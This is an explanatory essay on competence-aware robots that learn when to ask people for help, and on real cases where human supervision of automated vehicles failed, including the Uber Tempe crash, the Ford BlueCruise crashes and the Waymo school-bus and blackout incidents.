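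| Supervised autonomy | P(no response) × T + P(override) × τ |
| Unsupervised autonomy | The same as for supervised autonomy, with P(override) low or zero |

Suppose the car's attempts to pass the truck succeed 80 percent of the time, the driver always gets past, and the driver objects to 30 percent of the car's attempts. The chance of getting past in one step is 100 percent with no autonomy and 80 percent unsupervised. Under supervision, the driver takes over after objecting, so the chance is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1, or 86 percent. With verified autonomy it is 56 percent, because a refusal leaves the car where it was, which may be the safest place for it.

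A robot that can act only with approval might never finish its task. Basich and colleagues prove this with a case in which the robot's only level of autonomy is verified autonomy and the person refuses every action. They avoid the problem by including a level at which the person can always complete the task, even if very inefficiently.

They then define the robot's **competence** for an action a in a state s as

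χ(s, a) = the level l that minimises q(s, a, l)

Here q is the expected total cost of taking the action at level l and then following the best policy, calculated with the person's true response probabilities. Competence in this sense depends on both the robot and the person. If a nervous driver overrides every attempt to pass a truck, the car's competence for passing is low, no matter how well it can pass.

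### What help costs

In one of their simulations, a car plans routes through a town and pays the following for human involvement, on top of the cost of driving:

| Level | Cost of involving the person |
|---|---|
| No autonomy | 10 |
| Verified autonomy | 2, plus 3 if the person refuses |
| Supervised autonomy | 1, plus 10 if the person overrides |
| Unsupervised autonomy | 0 |

If p is the probability of an override, supervision has an average penalty of 1 + 10p. When p is below 0.9, this is less than the penalty of 10 for handing over. A car that estimates p at 0.8 will therefore still try the manoeuvre under supervision, with an average penalty of 9.

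Asking first is less attractive with these numbers. If the driver refuses as often as they would override, and the car hands over control after each refusal, verified autonomy has a cost of 2 + 13p, which is higher than the cost of supervision for every value of p.

The 0.9 threshold assumes that the driver catches every mistake. If the driver instead misses 1 percent of the cases that need an override, and each miss carries a penalty of 1,000, the expected penalty for supervision is about 1 + 20p. Handing over then has the lower penalty once p exceeds about 0.45. Even a small rate of human error can halve the range in which supervision is the better choice.

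Unsupervised autonomy requires no effort from the person, and the simulation assumes that nobody overrides the car at that level. If cost were the only criterion, unsupervised autonomy would rank best for nearly every manoeuvre, including those the driver considers dangerous. Competence therefore has to mean the lowest-cost level the person would allow, which makes the robot's safety depend heavily on what the person permits.

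### Asking permission to do more

A robot that never tries a higher level can't learn how the person would respond to it, but trying one without permission could be dangerous. Basich and colleagues' solution is **gated exploration**:

1. For a given action and state, the robot considers the levels it may already use and those next to them.
2. It picks one at random, favouring levels with a lower expected cost. In the basic version, the probability of picking a level with expected cost q is proportional to e^(−q). If the current level has an expected cost of 12 and the next one up has 10, it picks the higher level about 88 percent of the time.
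3. If the level is new, it asks the person for permission.
4. If the person agrees, it adds the level to its autonomy profile. Otherwise, the profile stays the same.

For example, a car might start out allowed to overtake at every level of autonomy except unsupervised. If people rarely override it in daylight, with clear visibility and little traffic, it asks to overtake unsupervised in those conditions.

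In the simulations, the program answered these requests instead of a person. It granted permission when the estimated chance of an override was below 15 percent in the route-planning task, or below 5 percent in the truck scene. A rule like this can easily miss a rare danger. Suppose one in 1,000 attempts to pass a truck happens in fog, and the driver overrides the car every time in fog but never otherwise. The overall override rate is then 0.1 percent, far below either limit.

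A real driver might remember the fog and refuse the robot's request, but the robot can describe that request only with the features in its model. If the model has no feature for fog, the robot will treat permission to pass trucks in daylight as permission to pass them in fog too.

Gated exploration also has no step for removing a level once it is added. Once the car passes trucks unsupervised, it may receive no overrides because nobody is watching, so it cannot learn from those passes that the permission was a mistake.

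### Two guarantees

A robot is **level-safe** if it never has permission to use a level that the person would not allow. Basich and colleagues prove that a robot that starts level-safe stays level-safe if it uses gated exploration. This holds because the robot can gain a level only when the person agrees to it.

This guarantee is weaker than its name suggests, because the paper counts a level as allowed if there is any chance that the person would permit it. If a tired supervisor would agree to a dangerous request once in a hundred times, the level counts as allowed, and a robot that uses it is level-safe even if it crashes.

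A robot is **level-optimal** if it acts at its competence in every situation. Basich and colleagues prove that a competence-aware system will eventually become level-optimal under these conditions:

- In each situation, the person's responses follow fixed probabilities that don't depend on what happened earlier.
- The robot keeps encountering every combination of state and action, without limit.
- The robot can get from its initial levels to the best one through neighbouring levels that the person would allow. If the person would allow unsupervised but never supervised autonomy, a robot that starts with verified autonomy may be unable to get there.
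- The robot keeps exploring until more responses would hardly change its choice of level, and then uses the cheapest level it has permission for.

The proof relies on the law of large numbers. As responses accumulate, the robot's estimates approach the person's true response probabilities. The expected benefit of one more response falls towards zero, and by then the robot can identify the optimal level.

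Rare situations make the second condition hard to meet. In earlier work by Basich and colleagues, a campus delivery robot looked for missing features only in situations it had met at least 30 times. A situation that occurs once in 10,000 trips would take about 300,000 trips to reach that threshold. A robot can learn faster by generalising from similar situations, but Basich and colleagues restricted this in the 2020 version of the truck scene because a wrong generalisation could cause a crash.

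### What happened in the simulations

In the route-planning simulation, Basich and colleagues used a simplified map of Amherst, Massachusetts, to compare the competence-aware car with one that always drove under supervision. On a fixed route, the competence-aware car had much lower average costs after fewer than 40 responses from the simulated person. It also changed its routes to avoid the town centre and the university, where pedestrians, blocked views and single-lane roads would have required more help.

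They also varied the simulated person's consistency. A person with a consistency of 0.8 follows fixed rules 80 percent of the time and otherwise responds at random. The car needed about twice as many responses to become level-optimal with this person as with one whose consistency was 0.9 or 1. Another simulated person started at 0.6 and improved by 0.1 after every trip, and the car learned about as quickly as with the more consistent people. But that person was perfectly consistent after four trips, so the result is little evidence about someone who improves slowly.

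In the truck scene, the car needed slightly more than 100 overrides to become level-optimal in every state it could reach, partly because the limit for granting permission was stricter.

The 2020 paper shows how the choice of level changed over time for a campus delivery robot that repeated one task:

| Share of actions at each level | At the start | After 25 trips | After 100 trips | After 150 trips |
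|---|---|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | 12.5% | 25.0% | 18.2% | 12.5% |
| Verified autonomy | 45.8% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Supervised autonomy | 0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unsupervised autonomy | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |

The robot needed about 275 responses to learn this task, and about 375 when its start and destination changed on every trip. It relied heavily on supervision for a while and then stopped, except that the person did the few actions it could not do alone.

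Similarly, in the 2022 simulations, the best level of autonomy was always either none or unsupervised. The simulated people followed written rules, such as overriding the car if it tried to pass without a view of the oncoming lane. Apart from random errors, they either always objected to an action in a given situation or never did. The simulations are good evidence that the learning method works when people are this consistent, but much weaker evidence about mixed cases, such as a manoeuvre that usually goes well but needs a driver's attention every time.

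### When a person's responses look random

If a robot's model doesn't distinguish push doors from pull doors, a person who always approves opening push doors and always refuses pull doors will seem to respond at random. The robot will still settle on a level of autonomy, but probably a low one, and it will ask for help with doors it could open.

Basich and colleagues use this apparent randomness as a sign that a feature is missing. Their method, **iterative state space refinement**, assumes that the robot records more features than it uses for planning:

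1. The robot looks for a state and action where it has plenty of data but still can't predict the person's response with confidence.
2. It searches the recorded but unused features for those that best separate one response from another.
3. It trains a new predictor with each promising feature, or set of features, on part of its data.
4. It tests the predictors on the rest of the data and keeps the best one only if it is clearly better than the current predictor.
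5. It adds the new feature to its planning model, which splits some states into several, and plans again.

The method adds features only when needed because each one multiplies the number of states. Basich and colleagues prove that if the robot records every feature the person uses, and the conditions on consistency and repetition hold, eventually no unpredictable states will remain.

Basich, Svegliato and colleagues tested this on a simulated campus in *Improving Competence via Iterative State Space Refinement*. Over 200 trips, the robot correctly added four features: the size of each door, how it opened, the visibility at crosswalks and the time of day. The time of day was a useful substitute for pedestrian traffic, which the robot could not measure directly. The researchers also tried to mislead the robot by making door colour match door size exactly in one building.

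By the end, the robot that could add features was acting at the right level in nearly 100 percent of states, while the version that couldn't stayed close to its starting point of about 93 percent. That starting figure was high only because most states contained no obstacle, so the more important difference is that the first robot eventually needed few further responses, while the second kept needing them at the same rate.

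The robot also needed varied experience. In an earlier experiment with one fixed task, it crossed only one crosswalk and never found the missing crosswalk feature.

They also tried the method on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. The robot first took the shortest path and needed someone to open a pull door. After adding door type to its model, it went through a push door but then tried another pull door, because it was not yet sure whether the problem was pull doors in general or one particular door. After a refusal, it chose a longer path with only push doors. This shows that the steps can work on a physical robot, but it is a single small demonstration.

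A missing feature may also have more to do with the person than with the danger. In one version of the truck scene, a simulated driver feels pressure from cars waiting behind and overrides the autonomous car when it waits, even if waiting is safe. The refined model correctly predicts these overrides, so the car learns to hand over control when there is a queue, which may suit the driver but does not make the car safer.

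### Overrides from two safety drivers

Basich and colleagues also analysed overrides by two safety drivers in a real prototype car. They calculated how strongly each of 11 features in the car's model correlated with three override signals. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

The drivers differed noticeably. For example, the correlation between one feature and one signal was 0.293 for one driver and −0.037 for the other, so a model of one driver's overrides may not work for another.

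According to the paper's text, no correlation exceeded 0.4 in either direction, but its table includes −0.410 and −0.549 for the second driver. The mistake doesn't change the conclusion much. Even a correlation of −0.549 accounts for only about 30 percent of the variation in a linear model, so no single feature came close to explaining when the drivers took over.

Basich and colleagues take the low correlations as a sign that even experts struggle to include every feature that matters to a driver. That is plausible, but several features together can predict a response that none of them predicts alone. For example, a driver might override only when it is both raining and dark. The correlations could also be low because the drivers were inconsistent. Basich and colleagues call their analysis preliminary, and it can't distinguish between these explanations.

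### Does the person know where the model is wrong?

Refinement relies on two assumptions that matter a great deal in the open world. The domain model must be accurate enough wherever the person allows the robot to act autonomously. The person must also respond consistently and understand the robot well enough to stop any action it can't perform successfully.

Basich and colleagues defend these assumptions in several ways:

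- The method is for robots that are already capable and whose designers have modelled the expected situations well.
- Training before deployment and standard rules for giving feedback can improve the person's understanding of the robot.
- Early mistakes matter less in the long run, because the person's responses should settle down as they get used to the robot, as long as its abilities don't change.
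- The robot doesn't need an accurate model of actions it may not take alone, because it will do something else or hand over.
- Detecting failures and recovering from them are separate research problems.

They also see an advantage in a robot that obeys limits without having the reasons for them. A person can forbid it to cross an icy pavement alone even if its sensors can't detect black ice. This is probably the best argument for the approach, because the robot benefits from information that its own model lacks.

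But that benefit depends on the person knowing about the danger. Designers couldn't list every situation in which the model would fail, and a competence-aware system needs a supervisor who can recognise those situations. It therefore moves much of the open-world problem from the designer to the supervisor. The supervisor's job is easier in that they can look at the road in front of them instead of imagining every possible road. But it is harder when they can't see the fault from the driver's seat, for example when the software has misread a sign but hasn't yet acted on it.

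The reply about early mistakes also depends on the robot's abilities staying the same. A software update can change what a car does well, and a driver who has learned to trust the old version may respond wrongly to the new one.

If the assumptions fail, Basich and colleagues suggest using the method to identify missing features and then correcting the domain model, for instance with a software update. In their earlier paper, they also proposed a signal that people could use to tell the robot they were unsure. This would help when supervisors are aware of their doubts, but not when they are wrongly confident.

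### How rarely can a robot ask?

A robot that eventually converges to the best level may still do a lot of harm on the way. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies that risk in a mathematical model where an algorithm makes a series of decisions and can ask a mentor for help. Each decision carries some chance of an irreparable mistake, so the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of the chances of avoiding it at each step. If that chance is 99.9 percent per step, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps is only about 37 percent.

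They proved that, in general, an algorithm must either query the mentor constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Trial and error doesn't work when a single error can't be undone, and with no restriction on how the mentor decides, past answers may provide no information about the next case.

Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that does almost as well as the mentor while the share of decisions on which it asks for help approaches zero. This holds when the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that an algorithm could learn in an ordinary setting, where mistakes are recoverable.

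This supports the general idea behind competence-aware systems by showing that a robot can learn to ask less without accepting a large risk of disaster. It also shows that success depends heavily on whether the robot can learn the mentor's decisions from what it observes. If a driver's decisions depend on fog and the robot has no record of fog, it may not be able to learn from past data when to ask.

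### Several people with different abilities

In the original system, one person supervises the robot and can always rescue it. Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein (2023), in *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness*, consider this assumption too strong for a fleet that shares a team of remote operators. Operators get tired or busy, and some have better connections than others. Mahmud and colleagues also describe the original system as assuming that the person is perfectly consistent, although it does allow for some random responses.

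The extended system also models the state of each operator, along with conditions such as the weather and the demand from other vehicles. In one example, a robot can reach the best destination only by crossing ice with an expert's help. An apprentice would probably steer it into the water. The expert and the apprentice are each on duty half the time. The original system can't distinguish them, so it estimates that human help on ice works about half the time, and the robot always goes to a less valuable destination. With the extended system, the robot crosses the ice when the expert is available.

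They tested the extension on a simulated drone that photographs four sites and can ask an operator to take or check the pictures. While learning, the extended system came to use the right level in 100 percent of cases, compared with 78 percent for the original. In a separate comparison, each system planned with full knowledge of its competence:

| System | Reward from the task | Cost of human help | Total |
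|---|---|---|---|
| Operator does everything | 262.5 | 240.8 | 21.7 |
| Original competence-aware system | 260.0 | 143.7 | 116.0 |
| Extended system | 212.6 | 24.4 | 188.2 |

The extended system earned less from the task itself but had the higher total because it needed far less help. The ranking therefore depends on the assumed price of an operator's time. If help cost less than about 40 percent of that price and neither system changed its behaviour, the original system would have the higher total.

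In a second simulation, of a delivery vehicle, the extended system's average costs were 1 to 19 percent lower on all eight routes, and the original system asked for help about twice as often. These results assume that the vehicle always has accurate information about whether each operator is busy and how good the connection is. A dispatch centre can record both fairly easily, but tiredness and distraction are much harder to measure. Another planner, described in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025), instead infers the user's expertise and chooses its level of autonomy accordingly.

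Other work relaxes different assumptions. In *Competence-Aware Path Planning Via Introspective Perception*, Rabiee, Basich and colleagues (2022) have the robot predict its failures without a list of possible causes. *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy*, a 2023 doctoral thesis, extends competence-aware systems to robots that observe only part of their surroundings. It also covers people who respond to what they expect the robot to do next. For example, a driver may brake because the car seems about to pull out. If the car linked the override to what it was doing at that moment, it would wrongly conclude that the driver objected to that action.

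### Learning whether help will be useful

A robot can also learn from what happens after people help. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a tunnel-exploring robot that can ask a remote operator to set a waypoint when it gets stuck. They don't assume that help is always good, because novices may misunderstand the robot and even experts sometimes intervene at the wrong moment.

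The robot learned from 134 recorded missions, supplemented with simulated interventions based on a study of 27 people. It learned to estimate how much progress it would make alone and how much would follow an intervention. During training, it received a reward of 1 for each step on which it explored new ground and −1 for each step on which it didn't. If an operator responded to a request and the explored area then grew, the reward was

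1 + 10 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

where Δ is the increase in explored area. A request that led to no progress earned −1. If nobody responded, the robot earned 1 if it stayed stuck, since the request had been justified, and −1 if it got moving by itself.

Jiang and colleagues compared this with simpler methods, including a rule that raised an alert if the robot moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds. They tested it in simulation and then with people supervising a physical robot. The learned policy explored more efficiently and made fewer unnecessary requests. It also gave novices more support without making experts perform worse.

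However, the reward formula could teach a robot to ask for help when it is about to succeed anyway. Even a tiny gain after an intervention yields a reward of about 6, while the same gain without help yields 1, and the formula doesn't subtract the progress the robot would have made alone. The penalty for unanswered requests discourages this behavior somewhat.

Measuring success by explored area also works better when a robot is stuck than when it is in danger. An operator who stops a robot at the edge of a shaft may prevent a serious accident without adding to the explored area. The intervention would count as useless, so the robot would learn to ask for fewer like it.

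## When does human supervision fail?

A competence-aware robot relies on a person to notice its mistakes and judge them correctly, and a robotaxi that asks for advice relies on somebody being free to answer. Each of these requirements has gone unmet on public roads. A test operator looked up from her phone only about a second before her car hit a pedestrian. A remote agent gave a car the wrong answer about a school bus. During a power cut in San Francisco, Waymo's cars sent more questions than its staff could answer promptly.

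### What a second check is worth

If a robot's errors cause accidents only when its supervisor misses them, the risk is

P(accident) = P(robot errs) × P(person misses the error, given that the robot has erred)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot makes a dangerous mistake on one trip in 1,000 and its supervisor misses one mistake in 100. If the two failures are independent, there is one accident in 100,000 trips.

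Now suppose that half of the robot's mistakes happen in fog or glare, where the supervisor misses half of them, and that the supervisor still misses only 1 percent of the rest. The supervisor then misses 25.5 percent of all mistakes, and an accident happens about once in 3,900 trips. Accidents are about 25 times as common, even though the robot makes no more mistakes than before. A company that tested its supervisors with staged faults in clear weather would measure the 1 percent miss rate but not the 50 percent miss rate in fog or glare.

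The two failures can also coincide without bad weather. A supervisor may pay less attention because the robot rarely makes mistakes, or may be unable to help because the same event has stopped many other robots.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how, in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Much of the remaining work is watching for events that rarely happen.

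Experiments have shown that even a highly motivated person can't monitor a system well for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace the human monitor, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

People also lose skills they don't practise. An operator usually has to take over because something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation and an up-to-date picture of what the machine is doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A driver who looks up from a phone may have only a second or two to work out what the car is doing.

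As automation improves, human supervisors can miss a larger share of its errors, though the system as a whole may still become safer. Suppose an operator misses 10 percent of a car's errors when it makes one every 100 trips, but half of them when it makes one every 1,000. Making errors ten times rarer then only halves the accident rate, from one in 1,000 trips to one in 2,000.

### How quickly do people take over?

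*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies measured the time from an alert, or from a visible hazard, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average across experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds. At 65 miles per hour, a car travels about 79 metres in that time.

The averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so it says more about how long they chose to take than about how fast they could react. Other differences matter more for safety:

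- Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds on average, or another 39 metres at 65 miles per hour.
- Drivers were a full second faster the second time they had to take over in an experiment.
- An alert saved 0.58 seconds compared with no alert. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, estimates a much larger effect, a reduction of 64.7 percent.
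- Conditions that slowed drivers on average also made their reactions more variable, so the slowest drivers fell even further behind.

Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Participants in a simulator know that researchers are watching them and probably expect something to happen, whereas a driver on the road may go months without having to take over. Drivers on the road could therefore take longer to respond, although real danger might also make them react faster.

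Earlier reviews that Zhang and colleagues cite suggest that a fully distracted driver needs at least 7 seconds' warning, and that 10 seconds is probably enough. At 65 miles per hour, a car must detect a problem 200 to 290 metres in advance to give that much warning. If its model contains nothing that would reveal the problem, the car may give no warning.

### Do drivers keep watching?

Many cars on sale have Level 2 systems, which need a driver to watch the road throughout. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) examines how people used one such system in a Volvo over four weeks. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, ran the trial with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

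According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), all three groups of drivers were more likely to eat, groom themselves or use electronics with partial automation on than with it off. Two groups did this more in the second half of the month, and the third did it more than 30 percent of the time throughout. Drivers chose when to switch the system on, so they may have used it more on easy stretches where looking away felt safer. That could explain part of the difference between driving with and without it, but not why two groups became more distracted as they got used to it.

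In a companion study, 14 people drove a Tesla for a month, covering about 12,000 miles with its Autopilot system on. When the car did not detect their hands on the wheel, it showed a reminder, then gave louder and more visible warnings if they didn't respond. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of reminders rose 26 percent, while the rate of escalated warnings fell 64 percent.

The drivers learned to stop a reminder quickly, but around the reminders they looked away and took both hands off the wheel more often than before. The escalated warnings alone would therefore give the false impression that the drivers had become more attentive. The study was small and the car was a 2020 model, but it shows that a system meant to measure attention can instead measure how well people respond to the system.

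### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, had data from the car and video of the operator. The timeline comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

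| Seconds before impact | The software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other"; predicts that she will stay still or move along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Still looking down |
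| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer round it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises that a collision is imminent and holds back braking for one second | Looks up at about this time |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Begins to steer left, at 39 miles per hour |

The software predicted an object's path partly from its type. Based on type alone, it predicted that a vehicle would follow its lane, for example, but not that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only while it classified them as a pedestrian. It never classified this woman as one. Each time it reclassified her, it also discarded her previous positions, so it treated her as a new, stationary object even though she had been walking across the road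 for several seconds.

Uber had the information to prevent this. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators occasionally encountered people crossing mid-block, and the operators' training covered such pedestrians.

The one-second pause was also deliberate. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so the software waited while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over, but it did not alert her when the pause began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision after the pause, the software was designed to slow the car only gradually, instead of braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.

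The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond. The average takeover time in the studies above is 2.72 seconds, so an attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

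The two failures were connected. The software held back its braking because a person was there to take over, and she had little reason to expect she would need to. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency" and cited research showing that people are worse at noticing failures in systems that rarely fail.

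However, she had set up the phone before the trip began, so the crash is better evidence of what happens without oversight than of a half-hour limit on attention. Uber had cameras pointed at its operators, but supervisors rarely checked the video. About five months earlier, the company had also cut the number of operators per car from two to one.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in automatic braking because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. This safeguard was valuable because it did not depend on Uber's classification of the pedestrian or on the operator's attention.

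When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it kept Volvo's braking system switched on, put two operators in each car and installed a camera system that alerted an operator who looked away for several seconds. It also changed the software to account for people crossing outside crosswalks and to keep an object's history when its classification changed.

### Two crashes with stationary cars

Two crashes involving Ford cars in early 2024 had the same combination of a gap in the automation and an inattentive driver. Both cars were using BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed on certain highways while the driver's hands are off the wheel. In San Antonio, Texas, one hit a stationary car at about 75 miles per hour. Eight days later in Philadelphia, the other hit the rear of two stationary cars at about 72 miles per hour. The crashes killed three people. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles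 Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reports no record of braking or steering by either driver or either car just before impact.

Above 65 miles per hour, the Fords' cruise control does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford designed it this way because the sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stationary vehicles, and sudden braking for no reason is dangerous on a highway. The owner's manual didn't mention the restriction specifically. The cars also had a separate emergency braking system, but Ford did not expect its detection confidence to be high enough to trigger braking at night and at high speed.

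Ford, like Uber, had avoided false alarms by leaving a rare and dangerous case to the driver. The driver in San Antonio was looking at the car's navigation screen. The system warned drivers only after they had looked away for five seconds, and a brief glance at the road restarted the count. A car at that speed travels 167 metres in five seconds. In principle, a driver could repeatedly look away for four seconds and glance up for one, spending 80 percent of a journey not watching the road without getting a warning.

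The Philadelphia crash is a less clear case because the driver was impaired by alcohol and driving about 27 miles per hour over the limit in a work zone, so she might have crashed in any car. In both crashes, the driver ahead had swerved round the stationary vehicles moments before, and the one in Philadelphia then lost control. Even an attentive driver might have found these hazards difficult to avoid.

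### A wrong answer about a school bus

A remote agent who answers a query from a car is paying attention, at least briefly, but can still be wrong. Texas drivers must stop for a school bus showing its stop signals. Federal regulators began investigating Waymo in October 2025, after one of its cars in Georgia failed to stop properly for a bus. Waymo found a software problem that could make a car slow or stop for a bus and then drive on. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company updated the software on 17 November and believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers.

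Eight weeks later, on the morning of 12 January 2026, a bus stopped to pick up pupils in Austin. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account:

1. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it.
2. Three other vehicles passed the bus.
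3. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. After a fourth vehicle had passed the bus, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
5. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind followed.

There was no crash, but remote assistance led the car to replace a correct decision with an illegal one. The car was right to wait, and it would probably have waited longer if nobody had answered. Usually, the worst remote assistance does is waste time.

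In replies to Senator Edward J. Markey after this incident, all seven companies said that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox, for example, said that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Waymo made the weaker claim that its system can reject a suggestion. But the car in Austin could not have judged whether driving on was safe without the fact it had asked for.

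An example with invented numbers shows what the car could do instead. Suppose it thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the signals are active, and agents answer such questions correctly 98 percent of the time. After one "No", the chance that the signals are active is

(0.6 × 0.02) / (0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.98) ≈ 3 percent

Even at that low probability, the car should wait if passing an active bus has a penalty of 1,000 and waiting has a penalty of 5, because the expected penalty for going is about 30. If a second agent independently also answers "No", the chance that the bus is active falls to about 0.06 percent and going becomes the better choice.

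The second answer helps this much only if the agents err independently. If both see the same blurred image, the second may make the same error as the first. The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent in the Austin incident answered as they did. That agent was in Michigan, so the incident is not evidence against Waymo's staff in the Philippines.

Austin's school district reported another incident on 14 January, and Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* describes one on 25 March. The district had asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were running, and Waymo refused. Philip Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asks how a company should decide whether to keep operating when there is proof its cars are breaking road rules. He points out that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars.

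Five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January, which supports Waymo's case. If its cars pass fewer buses than human drivers do, withdrawing them could lead to more violations. But the district's proposal would have affected only part of the day, and it would have worked whether or not the software and the agents could read a bus's signals. After repeated failures of the same kind, that is a good reason to limit the cars' operating hours rather than try another software fix.

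### How many robots can one person serve?

Even excellent remote staff can't help if they are all busy. **Fan-out** is the number of robots that one person can serve. If a robot sends a request every T seconds on average and each takes h seconds to answer, the most that one person can serve is

fan-out = T / h

If each robot asks for help once an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, one person can supervise at most 3,600 / 30, or 120 robots. The practical number is lower because staff need breaks.

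Waymo had 3,000 cars and 70 agents in February 2026. If each answer again takes 30 seconds and each car averages one request per hour, an invented rate, the work keeps 25 agents busy on average. If the cars send their requests independently, the number in progress will usually be within about ten of that average, so 70 agents would almost never be overwhelmed.

At four requests per car per hour, the work would need 100 agents. The 70 on duty can answer at most 8,400 requests an hour, but the cars would send 12,000, so a queue forms. If each car stops while it waits, it sends no new requests, and the queue stops growing when only 2,100 cars are still moving. The other 900 are stopped and wait about six minutes on average for an agent to respond. If the situation is also unfamiliar and each answer takes a minute, only about 1,050 cars keep moving.

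So a team with nearly three times the staff it normally needs can still leave much of its fleet stationary if a single event makes many cars need help at once. Paying 100 agents to be on duty at all times would solve the problem in this example, but 75 of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. At one point it affected 130,000 customers, according to Fortune (2025), and videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing. Smart Cities Dive reported that the stopped cars backed up traffic.

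Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. On the day of a large blackout, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and requests for confirmation rose suddenly. The resulting backlog delayed some answers and added to traffic congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked during smaller outages.

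The figure of 7,000 shows that the cars could often handle a dark signal. But Waymo did not publish how many requests the cars made, how many cars got stuck or how long they waited, so it is unclear how well the service as a whole coped.

Before Waymo gave its explanation, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested several possible causes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The power cut might have interrupted communications, or the cars might have rejected everything the agents recommended. He also thought the system for sorting and assigning requests might have been inadequate, which could cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. Waymo confirmed that there was a backlog, but not whether a better system would have shortened it.

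Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. If the car at the front of a line is waiting for an answer, answering the cars behind it first does not clear the street, so the order of the answers can matter as much as their number. An agent who deals with each car separately may not realise that one is blocking the others.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information they had lacked about regional power outages, so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. Because the requests had a common cause, this one piece of information can replace thousands of separate questions. Waymo also said it would improve its emergency plans and its training for emergency crews.

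When the cars ask fewer questions, people also have fewer chances to catch a mistake. How much protection the cars lose depends on how often the agents had said it was not safe to go. If the agents almost always agreed with the car, the checks mostly caused delay, but if they disagreed one time in 100, a person would have stopped about 70 of 7,000 checked crossings. Waymo has this information but did not include it in its account. Information sent to the whole fleet can also be wrong, and every car that uses it may then make the same mistake.

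### When stopping is unsafe

If nobody answers, the robot usually stops. But Bainbridge pointed out that some processes, such as an aircraft in flight, can't simply be shut down and must be stabilised instead. She argued that failures that develop within seconds need an automatic response, and that engineers should not build the system if they can't make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

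Whether a car can stop safely depends on where it stops and what is around it. The three people who died in the Ford crashes were drivers of stationary vehicles in highway lanes. A robotaxi that stopped in such a lane to wait for advice would be in the same position, and some cars approaching it at over 65 miles per hour might have cruise control that ignores stationary vehicles. Pulling over is usually safer, although it was the wrong choice for the Cruise car with a pedestrian underneath it.

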